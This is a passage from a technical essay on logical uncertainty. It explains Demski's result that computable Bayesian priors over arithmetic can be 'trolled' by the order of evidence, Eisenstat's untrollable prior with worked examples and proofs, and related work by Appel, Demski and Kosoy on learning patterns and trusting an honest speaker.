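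P(t1 | a) × P(t2 | a and t1) × … × P(tn | a and t1 and … and tn−1) = P(Tn | a)

where Tn is the conjunction of the first n theorems. This tends to 0, because all the theorems together have probability 0, and so the odds of a do too.

One fixed list of statements works against every such prior, so the troll never has to examine the prior or look for theorems that the reasoner doubts. The list can also be easy to predict. A polynomial-time program might generate it, while the reasoner's prior includes a far more powerful method of predicting sequences.

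Such methods work well on ordinary sequences. Suppose a reasoner gives a probability of 1/1,000 to the hypothesis that a sequence alternates between 0 and 1 forever. If the sequence does alternate, the product of the probabilities the reasoner gives to the observed terms never falls below 1/1,000, so its later predictions must quickly approach certainty. The corresponding hypothesis for the troll's list, that a and every theorem of PA are true, has probability 0.

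The reasoner can still learn to predict the troll. An announcement of the form "a implies t" is true whenever a is false, so the reasoner's confidence in the next announcement rises towards 1 as its confidence in a falls. It ends up expecting everything the troll says because the troll has convinced it that a is false.

Demski's version of the argument for a GLS-coherent reasoner who conditions on provability has a gap. He supposes that the product of the ratios has a positive limit, so there is a positive probability that ◊a holds and PA proves every "a implies tn". Since a also has positive probability, he concludes that there is a positive probability of all the theorems being true together. But two events can each have positive probability without ever happening together, and a may be false in every case where PA proves all the implications.

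The conclusion still holds, by the same argument that showed all the theorems together have probability zero. If the limit were positive, the reasoner could condition on ◊a and on PA proving enough of the implications to make the rest more than 3/4 likely. It would then give a probability above 3/4 to PA proving "a implies s" for every theorem s. For every anti-theorem s, the probability would be below 1/4, because if PA proved "a implies s" it would also refute a, contradicting ◊a. A program could again use these probabilities to separate theorems from anti-theorems, which is impossible.

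The fixed list can push the probability of a in only one direction. To make the reasoner's beliefs swing, the troll has to know when to switch from "a implies t" to "not a implies t", which it could learn, for instance, by asking the reasoner for its current probability of a. There is also no general bound on how long the troll will need. A reasoner who starts out nearly certain that the first million theorems on the list are all true will hardly change its probability of a during the first million announcements.

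Demski concludes that adding powerful sequence prediction to such a prior requires giving something up. One option is to use a prior that no program can compute, like the one Fallenstein proposed. Another is to weaken the prediction until it no longer converges to certainty about consistent patterns. The third is to let the probabilities be incoherent, so that accepting "a implies t" need not lower confidence in a.

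Throughout this argument, the reasoner learns only that each announcement is true (or that PA proves it). It does not consider why the troll chose that theorem. Considering that choice is the idea behind Eisenstat's prior.

### Proving the theorems first

A reasoner can also defend itself by proving theorems faster than the troll. If it has already proved t, then "a implies t" gives it no new information, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Demski accepts that this defence works if the reasoner is fast enough to stay ahead while keeping to its own order of proof.

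The reasoner can't protect itself by guessing what the troll will say next and proving it first. Suppose it expects to hear "a implies t1" and finds a proof of that sentence before the troll speaks. The proof lowers its odds for a just as the troll's announcement would have. If the reasoner keeps doing this, it proves the troll's whole list in the troll's order, and the troll has manipulated it as effectively as before.

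The order in which a reasoner proves statements may mislead it even if it ignores the troll. This was Demski's main worry. In May 2016 he did not know whether any order of proof would make these reasoners' beliefs converge. His argument about prediction therefore treats the reasoner as a passive listener. If some restriction on the troll guaranteed convergence, a theorem prover could follow the same restriction.

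### Unlucky runs without an adversary

The blogger nostalgebraist worries that a reasoner can reach extreme beliefs even when it meets logical facts in a fair order. Several facts in a row may happen to push a probability the same way, and we should expect such runs sometimes unless the order is chosen to prevent them.

Under the coin-tossing prior, the probability of a can swing widely even without a troll, although a troll would produce the swings sooner. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next fact is "a implies t" or "not a implies t", where t is a theorem the reasoner has not used before. Each fact is equally likely to halve or double the odds of a, so the number of doublings minus the number of halvings follows a random walk. After 100 facts, there is about a 48% chance that this difference is at least 8 in either direction. The odds are then at least 256:1 for or against a, so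 the reasoner is more than 99% sure that a is true or more than 99% sure that it is false. If the process continues forever, the walk will, with probability 1, pass every level in both directions, so the probability of a will come arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

A commenter on Demski's original post suggested that a balanced order might be good enough, even though the probability of a would not converge. In a balanced order, each "a implies t" comes with a matching proof that starts from "not a". The commenter asked what conditions a theorem prover would have to meet to limit the swings. In the coin-tossing example, it is enough to limit how far one kind of fact can get ahead of the other. If neither kind ever leads by more than three, the odds stay within a factor of eight of their starting value.

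Other priors make this harder because some theorems move the odds much more than others, so the prover would have to balance the sizes of the changes, not just count them. It would also have to do this for every undecided sentence at once, and an order that is balanced for one sentence may be unbalanced for another. Even if the probability stays within a narrow range, the reasoner's estimate isn't necessarily good. In the coin-tossing example, a strictly alternating order keeps returning the probability of a to 1/2 only because the prior started it there.

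## Eisenstat's prior: a Bayesian mathematician who cannot be trolled

When Demski presented the trolling result at MIRI, someone remarked that the reasoner's mistake was to ignore the source of its information. If a person shows you coloured balls from a ball pit, what you conclude about the mix of colours depends on whether they pick the balls at random. Similarly, a reasoner who expected a troll to show it mostly evidence against a sentence could discount that evidence. Demski recorded the remark in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* but had not found a good way to model it.

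In January 2018 he published a solution, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, based largely on notes by Sam Eisenstat, another researcher working on logical uncertainty. Eisenstat's reasoner assumes that the sentences it sees are drawn at random. This assumption is false when a troll is choosing them, but it still limits what the troll can do.

### The construction

Let μ be a computable probability distribution that gives every sentence of arithmetic some positive weight. A random process draws sentences from μ one after another, forever, and keeps each one that is propositionally consistent with those already kept. The prior probability of a sentence S is the probability that the process eventually keeps S.

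With probability 1, either S or "not S" eventually appears on the list, for every sentence S. This is because at least one of the two is always consistent with the list so far, and any sentence with positive weight will eventually be drawn if the draws go on forever. Each run therefore assigns true or false to every sentence, with no contradiction that can be found with truth tables.

The prior described so far is Demski's earlier one, with truth tables as the only test of consistency. Eisenstat's idea was to treat the order of the list as the order in which the reasoner learns sentences. When the reasoner hears its first sentence s, it conditions on "s is the first sentence on the list". When it hears the next sentence, it conditions on that sentence being second, and so on.

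After n sentences, the reasoner's probability for S is the chance that S is on the list when the draws continue from those n sentences. It would get the same probability by making the n sentences axioms and starting the draws again, so the two methods of updating that gave Demski different answers now agree. In the earlier example with A and B, where the two methods gave 1/3 and 3/8, both now give 3/8.

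### Which premise of the trolling theorem fails

The trolling theorem applies to priors that are computable, propositionally coherent and weakly non-dogmatic, and Eisenstat's prior has all three properties. It is coherent because each run gives a consistent assignment of truth values, and weakly non-dogmatic because any theorem might be the first sentence drawn. The argument for computability comes below. A troll could therefore manipulate a reasoner who used this prior and conditioned on the sentences themselves.

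The theorem's remaining premise is that a reasoner who hears s replaces P(φ) with P(φ | s). Eisenstat's reasoner instead conditions on "s was the n-th sentence shown", which implies s but carries extra information.

When Eisenstat's reasoner hears the announcement "a implies t", it divides the chance that this sentence comes next on the list given a by the chance given "not a". This likelihood ratio can be below 1, so an announcement can still lower the probability of a. But the troll can't make the product of these ratios arbitrarily small.

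### The bounds

Suppose that the sentences shown so far don't settle S by truth tables. Then S is consistent with all of them, and the process would keep it if it came up on the next draw. This happens with probability μ(S), so the reasoner's probability for S is at least μ(S). (The chance that S is the next sentence kept is usually a little higher than μ(S), because the process skips the draws it rejects.) The same argument applies to "not S", so

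μ(S) ≤ P(S | the sentences shown so far) ≤ 1 − μ(not S)

The bounds hold whatever statements the troll has made, true or false, and however many, provided they haven't settled S. But a troll who was able to lie could settle S by announcing "not S".

The bounds also limit the likelihood ratios. If S starts with probability 1/2 and μ(S) is 0.1, the odds of S can't fall below 1:9, so the ratios can never multiply to less than 1/9.

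### A worked example

Let a and "not a" have weight 0.1 each, and let t and "not t" have weight 0.4 each. These weights add up to 1. Every other sentence, including "a implies t", has negligible weight. By symmetry, a starts with probability 0.5.

The troll announces "a implies t". The next draw can now go four ways:

- With probability 0.1 the draw is a, and a is true.
- With probability 0.1 the draw is "not a", and a is false.
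- With probability 0.4 the draw is t. The announcement then places no restriction on a, so a and "not a" are equally likely to come up first. This contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the probability of a.
- With probability 0.4 the draw is "not t". Since a implies t, a is false.

The new probability of a is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A reasoner who conditioned on the sentence "a implies t" itself would get 1/3, so a single announcement moves Eisenstat's reasoner slightly further.

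Eisenstat's method has an advantage when the troll makes many announcements. Suppose the 0.8 is divided equally among n pairs (t1 and "not t1", t2 and "not t2", and so on) and the troll announces that a implies each of the t's. The probabilities of a are then as follows.

| Number of pairs | Eisenstat's reasoner | A reasoner who conditions on the sentences themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
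| 2 | 0.233 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.167 | about 10^−30 |

The middle column approaches 1/6. When there are very many pairs, drawing one of the t's makes almost no difference, because nearly all the others are still undecided. The truth of a depends on which of the remaining sentences is drawn first. If a is drawn first (weight 0.1), a is true. If "not a" (weight 0.1) or the negation of any of the t's (total weight 0.4) is drawn first, a is false. The probability of a is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 1/6.

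A troll can do better if it finds a theorem that the reasoner considers very unlikely. If "not t" had nearly all of the 0.8 and t had almost none, announcing "a implies t" would lower the probability of a to about 0.1. The probability can't go any lower, because there is always a 0.1 chance that the next draw is a.

### Why a program can calculate the prior

A program can calculate the probability that the list begins with any particular sentences. The first sentence is s1 with probability μ(s1). Given that, the second is s2 with probability μ(s2) divided by the total weight of the sentences consistent with s1, provided s2 is one of them. To estimate that total, the program uses truth tables to test sentences one at a time for consistency with s1. It can stop once the untested sentences have a negligible combined weight. It handles later positions on the list the same way.

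The probability that S appears anywhere on the list looks harder, since the list is endless. But until S is settled, each draw has a chance of μ(S) + μ(not S) of settling it. The chance that S is still open after m draws is therefore at most

(1 − μ(S) − μ(not S))^m

In the worked example, the chance that a is still open after 21 draws is less than 1%. If a and "not a" each had a weight of 1/1,000, it would take about 2,300 draws for the chance to fall that low. The program can calculate in advance how many draws to consider, then add up the probabilities of the cases in which S becomes true and put a limit on the error in the result.

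*Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* (Appel, 2018) identifies this known waiting time as the main reason the prior is computable. Demski's original prior had to check each new sentence for every kind of contradiction, which would require an oracle for the halting problem. A program could approach that prior's values with more and more computing power but could not compute how close it was.

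The calculation may be far too slow to use. A truth table for sentences with 300 different building blocks has 2^300 rows, or about 10^90. *Further Progress* adds that a reasoner who insists on full propositional consistency can't be uncertain about any question that a truth table would answer, even when the table is too large to write out. The prior allows doubt about arithmetic but not about very large puzzles built from "and", "or" and "not", though people are often uncertain about those too.

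### Why the probabilities settle

The bounds alone would let the probability of a in the worked example swing between 0.1 and 0.9 forever. Demski shows that such endless swings can't happen. If the reasoner eventually hears S or "not S", the probability of S goes to 1 or 0 and stays there. The difficult case is a sentence that nobody ever settles, such as an undecidable sentence when the reasoner hears only theorems of PA.

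The first of the proof's two steps shows that whether S turns out true or false almost always depends on finitely many sentences. A comment under Demski's post gives a simpler argument for this step than the post does.

Choose a small number ε, and then a finite collection F that contains S and is so heavy that the sentences outside it have a total weight q of less than μ(S) × ε/2. Such a collection exists because the weights add up to 1. Now consider every draw from μ, including those the process rejects. Each draw is S with probability μ(S), a sentence outside F with probability q, and some other member of F the rest of the time. The chance that S comes up before anything outside F is the chance that it comes up on the first draw, plus the chance that it comes up on the second after one other member of F, and so on. This is a geometric series:

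μ(S) + (1 − μ(S) − q)μ(S) + (1 − μ(S) − q)²μ(S) + … = μ(S)/(μ(S) + q)

Since q is less than μ(S) × ε/2, the sum is greater than 1/(1 + ε/2), which is greater than 1 − ε/2.

When S comes up, the process keeps it, in which case S is true, or rejects it because the sentences already kept make it false. In both cases the answer depends only on the announcements and on draws from F. For instance, if μ(S) is 1/1,000 and ε is 0.02, F has to include all but 1/100,000 of the total weight. About 99% of the time, S will then be settled before any draw falls outside F.

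The second step shows that the announcements eventually stop affecting F. If F has k sentences, there are at most 2^k ways to assign true and false to them. An announcement may rule out some of these assignments, but no later announcement can bring one back. So after some finite number N of announcements, the troll has ruled out every assignment it ever will.

From then on, announcements don't change which sentences in F the process would keep. If the same series of draws from μ starts at any two moments after N, the result for S is the same at both unless the series leaves F before it reaches S, which has a probability of less than ε/2. So the reasoner's probabilities for S at the two moments differ by less than ε/2. Since we can make ε as small as we like, the probability of S approaches a limit.

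The proof also limits how often the probability of S can move by ε/2 or more. Each such move requires the troll to rule out another assignment, which can happen at most 2^k − 1 times. This guarantee is weak in practice, because 2^k is about 10^301 if F has 1,000 sentences.

This result holds for every series of announcements, whereas the martingale theorem holds only for a set of series to which the reasoner gives probability 1. This matters because Eisenstat's reasoner, like the others, gives probability 0 to hearing only theorems. It is certain that it will eventually hear each undecidable sentence or its negation. If it hears only theorems, it hears neither, but its beliefs still converge.

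### Why the order makes no difference in the end

Suppose two teachers state the same infinite set of theorems in different orders. For any finite collection F, both will eventually rule out the same assignments, since finitely many theorems are enough to rule out each one and both teachers will reach them. After that, their students' probabilities for S differ by less than ε/2. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the two students approach the same limit. The limit therefore depends on μ and on which sentences the students hear, but not on the order.

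If the reasoner eventually hears every theorem of PA, each theorem ends up with probability 1 and the limit is fully coherent with PA. The limit isn't computable, so this is consistent with the earlier result that no computable prior can be coherent with PA. The reasoner's current probabilities are always computable and approach the limit, but no program can calculate, for every sentence S and distance ε, a number N of theorems that is enough to bring the probability of S within ε of its limit. Such a program could be used to calculate the limit, and then to separate the theorems of PA from the anti-theorems, which no program can do.

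The worked example suggests why a troll runs out of useful theorems. It can swing the probability of a only by using theorems that the reasoner still doubts. Suppose the troll has a large supply of these, whose negations have a total weight of 0.4, and wants to push a down and then up. It uses half of the supply for "a implies t" announcements, which lower the probability of a to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 1/4. It then cancels these by stating the theorems themselves, and uses the other half for "not a implies t" announcements, which raise the probability to 3/4. Four swings would require dividing the supply into quarters, and the probability would move only between 1/3 and 2/3. With infinitely many swings, the weight available for each must shrink towards 0, so the swings must shrink towards 0 too.

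### How far a troll can still push

Whether "untrollable" is a good name for this reasoner depends on the weight of the sentence in question. The weights add up to 1, so only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given positive threshold. For example, fewer than 100 can have a weight above 1/100. One commenter argued that the prior therefore remains trollable in a weaker but still important sense, since the probabilities of all but finitely many sentences can swing across nearly the whole range from 0 to 1.

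The floor is extremely low for most statements mathematicians might care about. Suppose μ gives a b-bit sentence a weight of about 1/2^b. A 100-bit conjecture then has a floor of around 10^−30. A troll can't necessarily reach such a low floor, but in the example it can get close. If a and "not a" each had a weight of 1/1,000 instead of 0.1, with the rest of the weight spread over many pairs as before, the "a implies t" announcements would lower the probability of a to 1/501. The opposite announcements would raise it to 500/501. The troll could make twenty swings between about 4% and 96% by dividing its supply of theorems into twenty parts.

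The commenter's claim that this is possible for "all but finitely many" sentences is slightly too strong. Suppose S is an undecidable sentence with a weight of 0.1. Putting any even number of "not"s in front of S gives a sentence with the same truth table, and therefore the same probability. Only a few of these sentences can have much weight themselves, but none of their probabilities can fall below 0.1, because the probability of S can't. The same is true of "S or B" for any B.

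The claim does hold for the building blocks, the sentences that truth tables can't break into smaller ones. Because the prior gives all the theorems of PA together probability 0, the random draws are certain to include an anti-theorem eventually. So for some number M, the first M draws will almost certainly include the negation of at least one theorem from some finite list t1, …, tm. Any building block a, with finitely many exceptions, is so rare that the first M draws are unlikely to include a sentence containing it, because a finite collection of sentences has almost all the weight and contains only finitely many building blocks. If the troll announces that such an a implies each of t1, …, tm, the draws will almost certainly make a false before they reach any sentence that mentions it.

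The troll can then state t1, …, tm, which cancels the implications, and use a new list of theorems to push the probability of a towards 1. It can repeat this for any fixed number of swings if a is rare enough. So for any level of confidence and any number of swings, such as a hundred between 1% and 99%, a troll can produce them in all but finitely many building blocks, but it can't keep any one building block swinging forever.

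The same commenter pointed out that we could choose a finite set of important sentences, give them most of the weight, and limit swings in their probabilities in practice. But the bounds limit the effect of honest evidence as much as they limit trolls. If "not S" has a weight of 0.1, indirect evidence, however good, can't raise the reasoner's confidence in S above 90% until S is settled. Lowering the weight lets the reasoner learn more from such evidence, but it also lets a troll move the reasoner's probabilities further.

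A finite list of protected sentences also seems arbitrary. The commenter's example was an infinite family like those in proofs by induction, where 0 has some property, 1 has it, 2 has it, and so on. These statements seem essentially alike, and nothing in the axioms suggests that the reasoner should hold steady beliefs about only the first thousand. But their weights have to shrink towards 0, so the prior can't give them all the same floor.

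Another commenter asked whether the reasoner's beliefs meant anything if a troll could move them within the bounds until a proof arrived. The reply was that the beliefs are not arbitrary, since they follow from a probability distribution over propositionally consistent worlds and converge even for sentences that are never settled. This is a good answer about the long run, but the reasoner has to act on its current probabilities and can't tell how close they are to their limits. If a troll has been choosing the theorems, the current probability of a light sentence may mostly reflect the troll's choices.

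### Expecting the draws to be random again

The guarantee holds even if the sentences are not random draws from μ, because the proofs allow any order. The reasoner only has to update as if the sentences were random. But it never stops believing that they are, no matter how long a troll has been choosing them.

In the worked example, the reasoner always thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the next sentence will be a or "not a". Suppose a troll says 100 sentences without settling a. The reasoner would initially have given this a probability of at most 0.8^100, or about 2 in 10 billion, but that 20% minimum still applies to the next sentence. If all 100 sentences had the form "a implies t", the reasoner would be no more inclined than before to expect sentences of this form.

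One reply compared this to someone who sees a long series of blue blocks, each deliberately chosen from a collection that she believes also contains many red ones. She should expect the next block to be blue too, but Eisenstat's reasoner keeps predicting the colour from its original beliefs about the collection. One commenter called this way of avoiding trolls "a bit cheaty", and another guessed that people accepted such flaws because the aim was to make the prior untrollable rather than good.

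Eisenstat's prior protects the reasoner by preventing it from learning how the troll selects its evidence, although the remark about the ball pit suggested that a reasoner should learn this. The floor under a's probability exists because the reasoner always gives a at least its original chance of being the next sentence. If long experience of never hearing a could lower that chance towards 0, the floor would fall with it. Keeping these expectations fixed also makes it hard for the reasoner to learn general patterns.

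## Why an untrollable Bayesian has trouble learning general patterns

Demski has called Eisenstat's prior "dumb". The prior treats sentences as random draws, limited only by propositional consistency, so the reasoner expects to hear any general law stated directly and doesn't infer it from instances.

Suppose a program p prints one large number after another, and the first thousand have all turned out to be prime. When p prints its next number, N, most people would be nearly certain that N is prime before anyone checked, but Eisenstat's reasoner would not be. In a truth table, "the 1,001st number that p prints is N" and "N is prime" are separate basic statements, with no connection to each other or to the thousand earlier results. If the weights are symmetric between "N is prime" and its negation, the reasoner still gives each a probability of 1/2.

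A teacher can supply the connections, but this doesn't help much. Let L be the law "every number that p prints is prime". As in the earlier worked example, let L and "not L" have weight 0.1 each, and divide the other 0.8 equally among a great many instances ("the first number that p prints is prime" and so on) and their negations. Once the teacher has announced that L implies each instance, the probability of L is 1/6. Each instance that the teacher then confirms removes one way for L to fail. When the teacher has confirmed a fraction f of the instances, the probability of L is

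0.1 / (0.2 + 0.4 × (1 − f))

This is 1/4 when half the instances have been confirmed, about 42% when nine tenths have, and 1/2 when nearly all have. The successes only return L to the probability it had before the teacher spoke. If L is true, the next instance is true, and if L is false, the next instance has a probability of 1/2, so the reasoner's overall probability for the next instance never rises above about 3/4. After a million primes in a row, the reasoner still thinks there is about a one in four chance that the next number won't be prime.

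An ordinary Bayesian might start by giving the law a probability of only 1/1,000 and otherwise treat its instances as fair coin tosses. Twenty successes would multiply the odds of the law by about a million and make this Bayesian 99.9% sure of it. No computable prior can treat every law this way, since none can give positive probability to all the theorems of PA being true together. But a computable prior can treat many narrower laws this way, and Eisenstat's prior doesn't learn those either.

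### Learning rules that the theorems obey

Alex Appel proposed an extension in *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, within days of the publication of Eisenstat's prior. He modeled it on a change that Fallenstein, Demski and Garrabrant had made to Demski's original prior. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* explains that their version samples programs instead of single sentences, and each program prints a possibly infinite list of sentences. One short program can print all of PA's infinitely many axioms, so the modified prior gives them a positive probability of being true together.

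Appel saw that he couldn't simply copy this, because it would remove the known waiting time that makes Eisenstat's prior computable. If the random process could adopt an infinite list, a sentence S might appear on the list at any point or never. In *Further Progress*, Appel says he thinks this rules out positive probability for any infinite list. He is right about the list of all PA's theorems, but not about every infinite list. For example, suppose a prior makes all the building blocks true together with probability 1/2, and otherwise tosses a coin for each one. This prior is computable and gives the infinite list of building blocks a probability of at least 1/2.

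He then argued that a reasoner can do without infinite lists. Suppose a program q prints claims that take too long to check, and every claim that anyone has checked was true. When the reasoner learns that q's next output is S, it should become nearly certain of S. This requires only a rule that rejects any list containing both "the n-th output of q is S" and "not S", not an opinion today about everything q will ever print. A program can check a finite list against that rule quickly. Propositional consistency is also a rule for accepting or rejecting finite lists, and Eisenstat's prior is the special case that uses no other rule.

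Appel's random process therefore draws rules as well as sentences. A rule is a program that reads a finite list of sentences and accepts or rejects it within a time limit that depends on the list's length. The process keeps a pool of rules and repeats three steps:

1. Draw a rule at random. Add it to the pool if it accepts the list so far, at every stage of the list's growth, within the time limit. Otherwise ban it.
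2. Draw a sentence S at random, with S and "not S" equally likely. Test every rule in the pool on the list extended by S and on the list extended by "not S". Ban any rule that runs out of time or rejects both.
3. Add up the weights of the rules that accept only S, and of those that accept only "not S". Choose between S and "not S" at random in proportion to these totals, add the winner to the list, and ban the rules that accepted only the loser.

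If the rules for S have a total weight of 0.03 and the rules against it 0.01, the process adds S with probability 3/4. (When no rule takes a side the proportion is 0/0. Appel's pseudocode doesn't cover this case, but a fair coin would be a natural choice.)

The reasoner updates as before, by conditioning on which sentence came n-th. A sentence that a rule favours is more likely to appear if that rule is in the pool, so hearing the sentence is evidence for the rule. The reasoner could therefore learn to trust q from q's record.

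Appel gives a good argument for choosing by weight. With enough searching, one can always find rules that fit every theorem so far and are wrong about the next one. If the process tossed a fair coin whenever rules disagreed, it could keep getting half of those cases wrong forever. Choosing by weight limits these errors, because the process bans each rule after its first mistake. Suppose the pool contains a correct rule with a weight of 0.001. The weights of all the rules add up to 1, so the rules that disagree with it can have a combined weight of 0.001 or more at most 1,000 times. After that, the correct rule outweighs its opponents whenever it makes a prediction, and their combined weight shrinks towards 0.

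Appel proves much less about the prior as a whole. Under the heading "Handwaving", he lists properties he expects it to have. A program should be able to approximate its probabilities in a known time and carry out the updates. The reasoner should eventually learn every rule that the theorems obey, provided the rule is quick enough to check. Appel was also confident that the reasoner could reach coherent beliefs without enforcing full propositional consistency from the start. It could then be uncertain about truth tables too large to write out, which Eisenstat's reasoner cannot be.

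### The hole that Appel found

Appel asked readers to find a flaw in the proposal and then found one himself. He had suggested replacing full propositional consistency with a rule that is easier to check, which rejects any list that contains an implication "a and b and … implies not S" along with a, b, … and S.

This rule can accept a list that leaves it no way to continue. Suppose the list contains a, b, "a implies not S" and "b implies not not S". These four sentences cannot all be true, but the rule accepts them because neither S nor "not S" is on the list yet. When the process draws S, the rule rejects it because of a, and rejects "not S" because of b. The process then bans the rule for rejecting both. A full truth-table check would have prevented this by rejecting the fourth sentence.

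PA's theorems can never produce such a trap, since PA is consistent. But the reasoner forms its expectations by imagining further random draws, and enough of these are nearly certain to produce one. So the reasoner can learn that the rule has always held and still be almost sure that it will eventually fail. Appel wanted it to be able to believe that such a rule would hold forever.

He considered letting the process halt at a trap and then rescaling the probabilities of S and "not S" so that they add up to 1. In a later edit, he wrote that a program could still approximate the result in a known time, though with very loose bounds. He promised a proof, but the post doesn't contain one.

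Appel also doesn't show that the new reasoner is untrollable. Eisenstat's lower bound on the probability of S holds because the process always keeps S if it draws S while S is undecided. In Appel's version, rules can outvote a drawn S, so the bound no longer applies. A troll might be able to teach the reasoner misleading rules that fit every theorem so far, and Appel doesn't establish whether beliefs about undecidable sentences would still converge.

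The known waiting time also makes the reasoner nearly certain that it will soon hear S or "not S", a difficulty Appel left open. If S is undecidable, a reasoner who had worked out that it was hearing only theorems of PA should expect to hear neither. Appel's process can't represent this expectation, because it bans any rule that rejects both S and "not S".

### Believing an honest speaker

In March 2020, Demski, in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, argued that no computable Bayesian can learn freely about a speaker's habits while trusting what the speaker says. Filtered evidence is evidence that someone has selected. The usual Bayesian advice is to update on the fact that the speaker chose to say X, and not just on X, which requires some model of how the speaker chooses. Demski makes four assumptions about a listener who follows this advice:

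- **A rich hypothesis space.** For any set of statements that a program can list, the listener gives some positive probability to the speaker listing that set.
- **Belief in the speaker's honesty.** The listener distinguishes X from "the speaker claims X at time n", and gives X probability 1 conditional on any such claim that has positive probability.
- **Minimal consistency.** The probabilities of X and its negation add up to at most 1.
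- **Computable beliefs.** A program can calculate the listener's probabilities.

A program can list the theorems of PA, so the listener gives some probability to the hypothesis that the speaker is following such a program. Suppose this probability starts at 1/1,000 for one particular program, and the listener's other hypotheses together give each statement on its list at most a 1/2 chance of coming next. Each statement that matches the list then at least doubles the odds that the speaker is following that program. After twelve matches, the odds are at least 4,096 to 999, and the listener is more than 80% sure that the speaker is listing the theorems of PA.

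For every theorem t, the listener is now more than 80% sure that the speaker will say t at some point. Since it believes whatever the speaker says, it must already give t a probability above 0.8. By minimal consistency, it gives every anti-theorem a probability below 0.2. A program that calculated the listener's probabilities could therefore separate the theorems of PA from the anti-theorems. No program can do this, so the four assumptions can't all hold.

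Restricting the listener to hypotheses that are quick to run doesn't avoid the problem. A speaker can repeat "1 = 1" while it works out its next theorem, so the listener can keep up with the speaker and predict every statement correctly. But the listener still can't calculate whether the speaker will ever say t.

A computable listener can satisfy any two of the first three assumptions. A listener who doesn't connect claims with facts can predict the speaker with one program and treat arithmetic sentences as coin tosses. A listener who gives every sentence probability 1, including contradictions, believes whatever the speaker says. Eisenstat's reasoner keeps the last three assumptions but gives up the first, because it gives probability 0 to hearing only theorems.

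The argument is closely related to an earlier result that a computable, propositionally coherent prior gives probability 0 to all the theorems of PA being true together. A listener who gives positive probability to an honest speaker listing all the theorems must also give positive probability to their all being true, which the earlier result rules out for such a prior. The new argument assumes far less logic, since minimal consistency doesn't even require the listener to know truth tables.

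Demski labels his result a theorem or conjecture, and he notes a gap in his proof sketch. The first assumption gives probability to sets of statements, but a set can be listed in infinitely many orders, and the calculation above starts with a listener who already suspects a particular order. Lévy's zero–one law, a standard result in probability, appears to fill this gap. It implies that if the event "the speaker lists exactly the theorems of PA, in some order" has positive probability, then some finite series of statements would raise that probability above 3/4. The rest of the argument then works as before. Applying the law requires the listener's beliefs about the whole infinite series of statements to form an ordinary probability distribution.

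The argument doesn't prove anything about trolling. It doesn't construct a troll or show that every listener with a richer hypothesis space than Eisenstat's is trollable. In the discussion under his post, Demski agreed that the result had less to do with filtered evidence than his title suggested. He wrote that, for research purposes, it was better seen as a negative result about giving Eisenstat's prior a richer ability to learn. Even read that way, the result doesn't rule out a prior that learns many, but not all, of the patterns a program can produce.

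### Is honesty the problem?

The argument still works if the second assumption is relaxed to require much less than perfect honesty. Suppose the listener is 95% sure that the speaker is listing PA's theorems, and thinks that any claim it ever hears from the speaker will be at least 90% likely to be true. It must then give each theorem a probability of at least 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, and the contradiction follows as before. To avoid the contradiction, the listener has to trust some of the speaker's future claims much less than this, even while the speaker's record is perfect. Demski also points out that Bayesian treatments of filtered evidence normally assume that observing X implies X, so weakening this assumption is a large departure from them.

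One commenter thought the problem was how the argument models the speaker and had little to do with honesty. The argument requires the listener to have beliefs now about everything the speaker will ever say, but no program can work out what every possible speaker will say, whether honest or lying. Even a listener who has the right program for the speaker may not know what it will eventually print.

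Demski replied that the Bayesian notion of belief cannot represent this distinction. A Bayesian listener who is sure of a hypothesis is already sure of everything it implies, even if working out an implication would take a million years. He also noted that each of his assumptions, taken alone, is compatible with having a perfect model of the speaker. The commenter is right that "the speaker will eventually say t" is hard to evaluate however honest the speaker is, but a listener who only has to predict the next statement never needs to evaluate it. For a listener who trusts the speaker, however, the probability of t today depends on how likely the speaker is to say t eventually.

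### Hypotheses that leave things out

Another approach is to use hypotheses that make predictions about only part of the world. Vanessa Kosoy's *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) considers a series of bits in which every second bit repeats the one before, while the other bits follow no pattern that the forecaster knows. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to give probabilities for all the bits, but an incomplete model can specify only the repetition. Formally, an incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that contains every mixture of its members. In this example, the set consists of all the distributions under which the repetition is certain.

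Kosoy proves that for any countable collection of incomplete models that meet a technical condition, there is a forecaster that learns every correct one. If the true distribution belongs to a model in the collection, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1. An adversary may choose whatever the model leaves open, even in response to the forecasts. The forecaster takes its predictions from the prices in a betting market, a method adapted from logical inductors, rather than from Bayes' rule. The theorem shows that suitable prices exist but not that a program could find them efficiently.

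In the discussion of the 2020 argument, Kosoy attributed the difficulty to the word "ever". Honesty means that anything the speaker will ever say is true. In her example, Bob asks Alice yes-or-no questions and rewards her for correct answers, while Carol tells Alice the answers to questions that Carol chooses. Alice would like to believe that any answer Carol will ever give to one of Bob's questions is correct. Using this belief could take unlimited computation, since Carol might not get to the question for a billion years.

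Alice can use a weaker belief, that any answer Carol has given or will give within the next 1,000 steps is correct. This model is incomplete because it doesn't predict which questions Bob will ask. Alice may be unable to simulate Bob, but if she can simulate Carol, she can combine the simulation with this belief to answer every question that Carol has covered or is about to cover. If the collection has a version of this model for every time limit, Kosoy's theorem suggests that Alice will eventually learn each one. But the theorem doesn't imply that she will have learned them all by any particular time, so it never requires her to assign a probability to every theorem at once.

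Kosoy also describes a version in which perfect honesty is manageable. Bob and Carol both ask questions and then reveal the answers, and honesty means only that a question has the same answer whoever asks it. Alice can learn this by remembering the answers she has heard. She can separately learn to simulate Carol and so answer all of Carol's questions. But if she believed both hypotheses together in the Bayesian sense, she would also have to know now the answers to questions Carol will ask in the distant future. With incomplete models, learning two hypotheses doesn't necessarily mean learning their conjunction.

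Demski liked the example but found the solution philosophically unsatisfying. An outside observer can see that Alice represents Carol's honesty as well as her limited computing power allows, but Alice herself has no concept of Carol always being honest. He would have preferred a reasoner who could suspect that Carol is perfectly honest and use approximations to reason about that possibility. He suggested testing this with conditional bets on what Carol would say if she eventually reached a given question.

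### Later work on learning partial rules

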